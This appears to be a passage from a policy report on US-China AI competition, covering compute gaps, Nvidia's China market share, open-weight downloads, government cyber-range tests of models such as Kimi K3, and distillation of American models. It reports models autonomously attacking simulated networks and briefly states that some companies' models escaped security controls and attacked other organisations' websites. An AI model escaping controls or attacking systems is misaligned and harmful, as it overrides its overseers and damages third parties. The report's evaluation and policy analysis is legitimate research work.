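These officials all kept the older goal of a lead in computing power. Sacks asked for "a large compute differential" over China in the same June speech, and the Action Plan calls for denying adversaries access to advanced compute. Selling to everyone except China would serve both goals. The administration has weakened its own argument about scale by taking a cut of Nvidia's export sales to China, which leaves the company with less to spend on research.

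Sacks has not kept to his own test either. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, he warned that the United States was in danger of losing the race. His evidence, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), was that a Chinese model had topped a coding leaderboard for the first time. The leaderboard measures capability, and its ranking could change with the next American release.

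### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been one of the most forceful advocates of the market-share argument. In October 2025 he said that the company's share in China had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, and that he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking this a good idea (Ma 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). He repeated the claim in 2026, saying that conceding so large a market had "largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*). He wants to sell China more Nvidia chips so that Chinese developers keep using American technology.

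Huang's company would profit from that remedy. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero* reported that $17 billion in Chinese revenue was at stake, and Huang has described the market for AI chips there as worth $50 billion. The figure of zero therefore needs checking, though his financial interest doesn't refute him.

The best check comes from the research firm IDC, which counts shipments. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, or 34 per cent of the market, while Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 per cent. IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia's share was about 63 per cent a year earlier, so it roughly halved, though Nvidia was still the largest supplier. Other estimates of Nvidia's share are lower.

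| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | 0 by October | 0 | Nvidia's share, apparently of official sales |
| IDC | 55% | 34%, January to June | Nvidia's share of AI chips shipped, in units |
| Bernstein, an investment firm | 40% | 8%, forecast | Nvidia's share of the AI chip market |
| TrendForce, a research firm | About 55% | About 10%, forecast | All foreign suppliers' share of high-end AI chips |

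IDC's figure for 2025 comes from The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, and the last two rows come from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Forecasts in this market have a poor record. In December 2025, TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take about 50 per cent of the high-end market in 2026, but it later raised its forecast to nearly 90 per cent.

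Huang was probably describing official sales. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026, when IDC counted 678,000. IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included smuggled ones. The count may also include some of the million or more Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, that 80,000 Hours says Chinese firms bought for AI in 2026. Whichever products IDC counted, Chinese developers were still buying hardware that runs CUDA, so they remained more dependent on Nvidia than "zero" suggests.

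Beijing also caused part of the fall. The US government had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but in April 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them. Kumar and Sahu's *From Chips to LLMs* quotes his explanation and puts China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 41 per cent in 2025, up from less than 10 per cent in 2020. Chan attributes much of the urgency behind that rise to American controls, but notes that Beijing had aimed since 2014 to lead the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030, so Nvidia would presumably have lost some sales even without the controls.

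### AI infrastructure outside China

Sacks's test covers the whole world, not just the one country in Huang's figure. Good counts of Chinese AI infrastructure abroad are hard to find, but the production figures given earlier limit how large it could be. Nvidia produces about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei, so even if Huawei exported all its chips, they would make up under 4 per cent of the two companies' combined output. Huawei sells mainly at home, where analysts doubt that Chinese suppliers can meet demand. If "American technology" means chips that American companies design, the United States had already passed Sacks's 80 per cent mark when he set it and is still well above it.

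The test is harder to apply to cloud services, because a data centre's owner, chip designer and user may come from three different countries. According to 80,000 Hours, the Chinese company Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from America's Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Most of the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad is in Malaysia and Singapore. All of it counts as American technology, even when Chinese companies use it to train their models.

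Chan reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their AI cloud services in emerging markets, but he gives no market share. Spending suggests that they are starting from far behind. Chan puts planned 2026 spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, compared with Alibaba's $53 billion over three years. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cites estimates for 2025 of at least $350 billion for the same four American companies and less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, though another bank put the Chinese figure at $98 billion. These totals include investment at home, so they don't measure how little Chinese companies have built abroad. More direct evidence is that so many of them rent capacity in other companies' data centres, although they may do so partly because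 export controls stop them from buying the chips.

### Downloads, tokens and revenue

Chinese developers do best when measured by downloads of open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open-weight language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in the summer of 2025. From late 2023 to March 2026, Chinese models were downloaded 1.15 billion times and American models 723 million times. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

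Other measures of model use give very different shares.

| Measure | China | United States | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand, to March 2026 | 56% | 35% | All downloads since late 2023 of about 1,500 prominent models |
| Hugging Face, year to March 2026 | 41% | Less than 41% | Downloads on the site |
| Stanford researchers, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | Downloads on the site |
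| OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7% | At most 27.3% | Tokens that the ten most-used open models processed |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | About 9% | About 91% | Combined revenue of six Chinese AI firms, OpenAI and Anthropic |

The Stanford figures, which come from The Decoder, cover an earlier period, before most of the growth in Chinese downloads. The shares also depend on which models are counted. Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads over the past four years to models from individuals or groups with no clear home country. Lambert and Brand left most of those models out, which raises both the US and Chinese shares. Despite these differences, China leads in all three download counts.

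Downloads measure use poorly. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download, so a program that fetches the same small model every night for testing adds 365 a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it to answer a million customers adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, small by current standards, account for about three-quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as six entire companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Lambert and Brand still trust the overall trend because it matches the other usage data they could find.

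One of those sources is OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Chinese models' share of its open-model traffic rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in 14 months. But this excludes closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which make up most of what customers pay for. Luong also repeats a claim that 80 per cent of American startups build on Chinese models, which is one investor's rough estimate, not a survey result.

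American companies lead in revenue, however. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Lower prices explain part of the difference. Luong found that in January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the two had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. If Chinese models always cost a quarter as much, a tenfold American lead in revenue would be only a 2.5-fold lead in tokens sold. Neither ratio counts people who run free models on their own computers.

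Much of the case for market share doesn't apply to free downloads, which bring in little money for research and don't lock users in as CUDA does. Meta's Llama was the base for 44 per cent of new adapted models on Hugging Face in August 2024 and 11 per cent in February 2026. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-model traffic fell from 37 per cent to zero in a year. The Chinese models that replaced Llama could presumably lose their users just as fast.

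### Diffusion through the economy

Some analysts give less weight to sales and downloads than to diffusion, the spread of a technology through the ordinary work of an economy. Much of the historical argument for this view comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power by spreading slowly through many industries, so the country that dominates the newest industry may not gain the most. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial economy. Ding's explanation is that the United States spread machine-based manufacturing more widely and trained enough ordinary engineers to do so.

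Luong applies a similar idea to China's open models, describing two feedback loops. In the first, developers adapt one another's published models, and the improvements spread. In the second, factories and robots that run these models generate data for training better ones. Chip controls mainly restrict the training of frontier models, but a factory may need only a small model to inspect its products. She cites Nvidia researchers who found small models 10 to 30 times cheaper than frontier ones and expected them to do most routine subtasks in AI agents. China could therefore gain a lasting industrial advantage even while its best models stayed behind those of the US.

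Chan thinks the United States would have a decisive advantage if the outcome depended only on compute and a race to human-level AI, but that China is running several other races too. Beijing's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, health care and government services, and the Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise argues that the countries that build frontier models won't necessarily benefit most from them.

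There is good evidence for Luong's first loop, since developers built 70 per cent of new adapted models on Chinese ones by February 2026. But Americans can use those models too, and Airbnb runs much of its customer service on Qwen. The evidence for the second loop is thinner. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut repairs by a fifth and saved about $140,000 a year. She also quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai, who in 2025 called China's best data "fragmented and scattered", and notes that Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data. Ding has argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so his theory doesn't automatically favour China.

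Few available figures show which country leads in AI adoption. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month and ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week, but ChatGPT's users are spread around the world, so the count is little guide to adoption in the American economy. The US administration conceded in the Action Plan that the bottleneck was "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations and in fields such as health care. It also recommended regular comparisons of how far American, rival and adversary security agencies had adopted AI.

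### Whether adoption follows capability and compute

The usual reply to the diffusion argument is that people adopt the best model they can get, and that a country needs chips to run it for them. Lambert and Brand's data support the first claim. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, and total downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones about eight months later. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption because developers choose the best open model by default. There are exceptions: two large American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, drew far more downloads than is usual for models of their size, and China's DeepSeek V3.2 drew far fewer.

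Kumar and Sahu argue that China can't yet make enough chips to run a model like DeepSeek V4 across its economy. They estimate that only about 20 per cent of the chips made with China's most advanced process work. A large model also has to run on many chips at once, which can spend up to half their time exchanging data, and the connections between chips are slower in Chinese systems. However, Luong notes that data centres in three regions where local governments offered them cheap electricity were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity, so the problem isn't simply a shortage.

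A shortage of chips in China limits what Chinese companies can host and charge for. It limits the use of their open-weight models abroad much less, because a foreign company that downloads Qwen supplies its own computing power, often from American chips. This may partly explain why Chinese developers lead in downloads but not in revenue. It also means the compute gap protects American companies' sales better than their share of use.

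The best model can't win market share if customers can't use it. While the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 kept Anthropic's two strongest models switched off, they had no users outside the company. The order may have kept dangerous capabilities from spreading, but it also gave up market share.

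## Whether dangerous AI capabilities have been kept from spreading

Compute, model capability and market share all measure how far ahead the United States is. Some writers would instead judge AI policy by the nuclear standard, which means choosing a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help, and finding out who has it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", with a licence for every sale, a record of where each chip is and inspections to catch smuggling. They also want companies to guard their best models' weights (the trained parameters) against theft. But they aim these measures at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They would restrain China through deterrence, with each superpower threatening to sabotage the other's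 attempts to dominate through AI. On their view, nonproliferation would fail if a terrorist group got a powerful hacking model, but not if a Chinese company did.

They also think a very large lead could be dangerous, because they expect a superpower that is falling far behind to sabotage its rival's projects. An American policy that achieved "as large of a lead as possible" might therefore provoke attacks on American data centres.

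Belfield applied the nuclear analogy to China too. He described the chip controls of October 2022 as the beginnings of "a de facto non-proliferation regime", and in 2024 he judged them mostly successful at limiting adversaries' ability to buy or build the best AI chips. Limiting access to chips stops the spread of capabilities only if developers can't get those capabilities without the chips, and Belfield accepted that better algorithms would weaken his case. He also noted that chips, unlike uranium, go out of date within a few years, so a country can't get round an embargo for long by stockpiling them.

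### The same simulated attack in April and July

The best-documented test of whether a dangerous AI capability has spread is in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones", to test whether AI models can carry out a 32-step attack on their own. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

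In July, CAISI (2026) reported in a joint assessment with AISI that Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already finished it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

The agencies also tested K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the leading American models' average score and the code-execution result for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

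| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Browser flaws with code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 finished the network attack, which is evidence of spread by the nuclear standard. In April only American companies had a model that could do this, and a little over three months later a Chinese company had one too. A supporter of the lead goal could also rightly point to the browser flaws as evidence that the US is still ahead, since K3 never achieved code execution there and the leading American models did so about half the time.

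The statistical evidence that the US leads is stronger than the evidence that K3 has caught up. A model that finishes the network attack 30 per cent of the time would finish at most once in about 15 per cent of ten-attempt trials, so the results hardly distinguish K3 from Mythos Preview. On the browser flaws, a model with a true success rate of 7 per cent would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 41 tries. K3's rate is therefore probably below 7 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the American models. But a single finish shows that K3 can complete the network attack, much as a single test explosion shows that a state can build a bomb.

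The American lead is also smaller for an outsider who wants to misuse a model. The agencies tested the American models with safeguards off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a more capable American model that refuses.

The Decoder suggests that safeguards may also explain K3's weakness on the browser flaws. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges, those answers would have included few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. If this hypothesis is right, an American company that restricts what its public models will do also slows the spread of dangerous skills by distillation.

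Much of the gap on ExploitBench had closed by the autumn. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 74.7 per cent (IT之家, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*), almost the average of the leading American models in July. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* also puts it only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. But by then the newest American models scored between 83 and 100 per cent. The autumn scores come from Moonshot's announcement rather than a government test, so the comparison with July is rough.

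### A cyber lag of four to seven months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published shortly before Moonshot released K3's weights, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The upper figure comes from a network test, The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. DeepSeek was more than seven months behind on The Last Ones, because its V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at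 the cyber frontier when it came out.

AISI had not seen an open model match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April, and it would not predict how long that would take. Within weeks, K3 finished the network attack, though much less reliably than the best closed models. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire put K3 about six months behind on cyber, close to most estimates of the general capability lag.

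### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up all these powers, as AISI points out. Users can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, run it where nobody can monitor them and pass on copies. The licence for K3.1 Pro expressly allows modification and redistribution, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

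The US chip controls target China, but a model that a Chinese company publishes is available in every country. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July as a service under its own control, then posted the weights on 27 July. For Hendrycks and his co-authors, the later date would be the important one. After that, anyone could have the capability, and nobody can list who does, so it is impossible to make a count like that of the nine nuclear-armed states.

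Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found attackers using DeepSeek's open model against organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek trailed far behind on AISI's network test, so a model probably doesn't have to be near the frontier to be useful to criminals.

Some people still lack the hardware to run the largest models. IT之家 puts the weights of K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. Holding even the compressed version in memory would take 18 of Nvidia's H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. That is far beyond a home computer, but most governments could manage it, as could a criminal group willing to rent. McGuire notes that the cloud chips able to run K3 are almost all American. Cloud companies could therefore refuse suspicious customers, if they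 could identify them, but they couldn't stop anyone from running a smaller model on a laptop.

### What renunciation would look like

South Africa dismantled its bombs, and inspectors could check its account against the enriched uranium it had produced. An AI company or government could do something comparable by dismantling its computing clusters, withdrawing a model and destroying every copy, or accepting limits that outsiders can verify. None is known to have done any of these, though some companies have held back part of what they could release.

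Moonshot's K3.1 Pro comes closest to a case of a dangerous capability being kept from spreading. The company removed hacking-related material from the model's training and reported that the model solved 81.0 per cent of the problems on an internal cyber test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the restrictions. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody has independently verified these results and that the restricted model still beat its predecessor. Moonshot must have had the stronger version to make the comparison, so it had the capability but did not release it.

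The stated aim of Moonshot's policy is to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This would stop Moonshot from releasing an open model with a hacking ability that no other model has, but it could still publish anything up to the level of the best existing model. That limit rises whenever an American company releases a better model.

Other companies have restricted access. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model and that Tencent reduced Hy4's hacking ability before release. Anthropic kept the weights of the two models it switched off in June.

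China's government may go further. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and the draft could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. This would be a supply-side control rather than a renunciation, because China would keep the tools. Charles Li, an analyst whom Ding and Anderson quote, thinks Beijing increasingly regards them as strategic assets. The ban could do more than American chip controls to keep third parties from getting dangerous models, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models.

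A government that did renounce an AI capability would struggle to prove it, because it could delete a model and keep a copy elsewhere. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose verifying that AI chips are decommissioned, but only broken or obsolete ones, so that nobody secretly resells them. Research is even harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new methods behind two leading models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. He lists 28 measures that might help, including rewards for whistleblowers and permanent auditors inside AI companies, but some are not ready for use. Large data centres are easier to find, so if a government can verifiably renounce anything, it will most likely be the biggest training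 runs.

### Thresholds, reliability and copies

A nuclear explosion is a fairly clear threshold, despite the disputes about Israel and India. Governments have not agreed on a comparable threshold for AI. Finishing The Last Ones would be a convenient one, but the test's network has a route deliberately left open for the attacker, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to do so and gave it initial access.

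AISI has since built a harder test, a simulated network called Zero Energy that has modern protections and no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into it in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. However, the network has no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

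The capability had spread by July if the threshold is The Last Ones, but if it is Zero Energy, only American models are reported to have crossed it. An observer who raises the threshold whenever American models improve could keep reporting that China had not crossed it, but would be measuring the American lead. Belfield's account of AI regulation contains a similar problem. Several governments apply extra scrutiny to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and they intend to raise that figure over time so that it covers only the few largest models.

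A yes-or-no count of which models have a capability also understates how much reliability matters. If K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is 10 per cent, an attacker using it would need 22 independent attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. With a model that succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the attacker would need two. The extra attempts cost only money on a simulated network, but each failure on a real one might alert the defenders.

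The last objection, from Heim, is that the number of copies matters. A nuclear-armed state uses up a warhead when it fires one, but a model's owner can run as many copies as its chips allow. This is a good reason to care about the compute gap between states, but it is less reassuring about small groups, because individual attacks are cheap. The median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy was $168, so $10,000 would pay for nearly 60. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though neither model completed half the steps on average.

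### What defenders did with the Mythos interval

People who favour a lead usually accept that hacking capabilities will spread, but argue that even a few months of exclusive access lets defenders find and repair the weaknesses that a later model would exploit. AISI calls the lag "a preparation time" for this reason. Delay can then be valuable even if the rival is certain to catch up, whereas in the nuclear cases it helped mainly by giving a government time to change its mind.

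Mythos Preview is a test case because Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive work. The model helped Firefox's developers with their burst of bug fixes and also found a flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Defenders had a little under four months before Moonshot published K3's weights, and about seven months before it published K3.1 Pro's in early November.

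A fix protects only those who install it. Suppose developers release a fix for a flaw at the start of the interval, and a fifth of the remaining vulnerable systems install it each month. After four months 41 per cent would still be exposed, and after seven months 21 per cent. The monthly rate is invented, but the example shows why three extra months could help defenders a lot even though they barely change who eventually has the capability.

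The organisations most at risk from K3 may have gained the least. CAISI thought K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies, which are unlikely to have been among Anthropic's selected partners. These companies would benefit from more secure versions of Firefox or curl if they kept their software up to date, but many of their weaknesses come from how they set up their own networks, which a software company can't fix for them.

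Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that restricting Mythos hardly matters because freely available models are already extremely useful for offensive hacking. The attacks with DeepSeek's model support that. But K3 failed on all 41 browser flaws in July, which suggests that the most serious abilities were still scarce three months after Mythos Preview's release and that the restriction probably delayed their spread for a while. The restriction did not stop the leading companies' models from causing harm. Over the summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had escaped security controls and attacked other organisations' websites.

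Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks the interval prevented. The available evidence is of fixed bugs, some of which might never have been exploited. A more direct test would be to run K3.1 Pro against the April and November versions of the same software and compare how many flaws it could exploit in each.

Defenders also have to repeat the work each time frontier models improve. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models still trail the frontier by AISI's figure of four to seven months, one that can break into Zero Energy could appear between January and April 2027.

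## Why a large compute gap has produced a small capability gap

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that American AI companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. According to ChinaTalk, the ratio compares the top labs in each country and includes chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Supporters of the chip controls can cite the ratio as a commanding lead, while critics can cite the short lag as evidence that chips hardly matter.

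The capability gap is small partly because even a large advantage in computing power is worth only about a year of progress. Chinese labs also owe some of their progress to American ones, most controversially through training on the answers of American models.

### Turning a ratio into months

A lab can improve its models with more chips or with better algorithms and data, which get more out of each chip. Researchers combine the two in a measure called "effective compute". A lab that doubles its computing power and triples the efficiency of its methods increases its effective compute sixfold.

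The earlier formula for converting a ratio into a lag applies to effective compute too. If the leader's grows by a factor g each year and is R times the follower's, the lag of T years satisfies g^T = R, so

T = ln R / ln g

By McGuire's figure, the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year, and better methods might multiply effective compute by another factor of three, which makes g about 13. With R = 16, the lag is about 13 months. Doubling the ratio to 32 would add only about three months, the time the leader takes to double its effective compute. Disputes over how to count chips also matter less because the lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio. Ratios of 5 and 12, both defensible for the end of 2025, give lags of about 8 and 12 months.

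This calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that the leader has grown steadily, that labs in both countries have equally good methods at any given time, and that they devote the same share of their chips to developing models. If Chinese labs devoted twice the share American labs do, the ratio of chips used for development would be 8, and the lag would be under ten months without any copying.

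The result is even more sensitive to g, and the software part of g is poorly known. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some assumptions could change estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten. The highest figure here comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One person who replied thought gains of 16 to 26 times a year were more reasonable, though perhaps still slightly high, and a factor of three was too low.

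| Assumed yearly growth | g | Lag from a sixteenfold ratio | Lag minus the measured 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute 4.2, no software progress | 4.2 | 23.2 months | 16.7 months |
| New chips 2.5, software 3 | 7.5 | 16.5 months | 10.0 months |
| Training compute 4.2, software 3 | 13 | 13.0 months | 6.5 months |
| Training compute 4.2, software 16 | 67 | 7.9 months | 1.4 months |
| Training compute 4.2, software 60 | 252 | 6.0 months | −0.5 months |

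The last column shows how much of the puzzle computing power leaves unexplained, which ranges from nearly a year and a half to a negative value. The two bottom rows probably understate this amount because they use estimates of how fast the cost of matching an existing score falls. Distillation is one reason it falls, so those estimates already include some of the effect that the calculation is supposed to leave out.

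### Learning from another model's answers

Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but there is a good technical reason distillation would help a lab short of chips.

American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5 per cent in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts hard problems repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed. A trailing company can skip much of this trial and error by training its model on a stronger model's solutions. The newspaper cites a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training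 on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a lab can also use the stronger model to clean its training data or grade its own model's work. Some grading requires a very capable judge, such as checking whether a model has translated a large program into another programming language without losing any features.

In April 2026, Toner (2026) told a Senate committee about the most detailed accusation up to then, Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CNAS cites an estimate that these exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, compared with about 6.4 billion in the worked examples on which DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five Chinese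 firms in five months, according to Hindustan Times. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* cautions that such figures are company allegations that nobody has independently verified.

China denies extracting capabilities from American models, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). At meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Late that month, Beijing accused American companies of copying Chinese models and threatened trade retaliation (La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026)). Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics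 of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. Several leading Chinese labs, which Tom's Hardware does not name, deny that distillation produced their major advances.

Much of this disagreement is about whether distillation is improper. It is not illegal in itself, and Toner describes the American companies' complaint as one about a breach of their terms of service. Whether a lab had permission makes no difference to the size of the lag. There is independent evidence that Chinese developers distill American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found firms and universities using OpenAI's models to build training data for Qwen and other systems. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers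 also build products on Chinese open models.

### How many months distillation is worth

ChinaTalk considers an estimate by the Institute for Progress the best work so far on this question. Based on how capabilities have historically grown with computing power, the institute expects the sixteenfold ratio to produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, though evidence is scarce and includes DeepSeek's experiments with R1. 80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so halving the lag is equivalent to reducing the ratio from 16 to its square root, 4, which would take four times as many chips.

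DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by training them on R1's answers. Epoch AI reports that the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, not far behind R1's 79.8, while the version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Epoch also found that distilled models needed several times less initial training compute than ordinary models to reach the same score on one science test, and multiple factors of ten less on a mathematics test. An estimate calibrated on R1 therefore depends heavily on which test is used.

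Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of skills several times over. At g = 13, a threefold saving equals about 5 months and a sixfold saving about 8, so the institute's 6.5 months is plausible. But DeepSeek's student models learned from the full reasoning of a teacher model in the same company, and American developers try to hide their models' reasoning from outsiders. The student models were also smaller than a frontier model. For both reasons, it is uncertain how well the result carries over to a large lab copying Claude.

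Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk reports that other estimates are in a similar range but vary considerably. Measuring the effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

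The measured lag may also understate the true one. A ChinaTalk article suggests adding two months for unreleased American models, and Ihle's private tests put the lag at eight to ten months. If the true lag is nine months and the compute gap alone would produce a lag of 13, Chinese labs have to make up only four months by other means. Epoch suspects that distilled models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. If so, distillation would narrow the gap on public tests more than the gap in ability.

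*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese progress would not stop or slow substantially without access to American models. It says that a frontier model's answers give a new model an excellent start on reasoning, but that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the distillation campaigns Anthropic reported had a "very mixed" impact, partly because most distillation is routine data processing that many models could do.

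This scepticism conflicts less with the institute's estimate than it may seem to. If distillation moves a lab from 13 months behind to 6.5, it closes half the gap but accounts for much less than half of the lab's capability, because the lab still had to achieve all the earlier progress.

### Cheaper data and proven methods

A follower gains from more than the leader's answers. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider, and suspects that the total benefit to China is somewhat larger than 6.5 months. Frontier labs pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Months later, vendors often sell the same products to more buyers at far lower prices. In ChinaTalk's example, two identical labs get the same training results, but the one that waits pays a tenth of the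 price and can spend the savings elsewhere.

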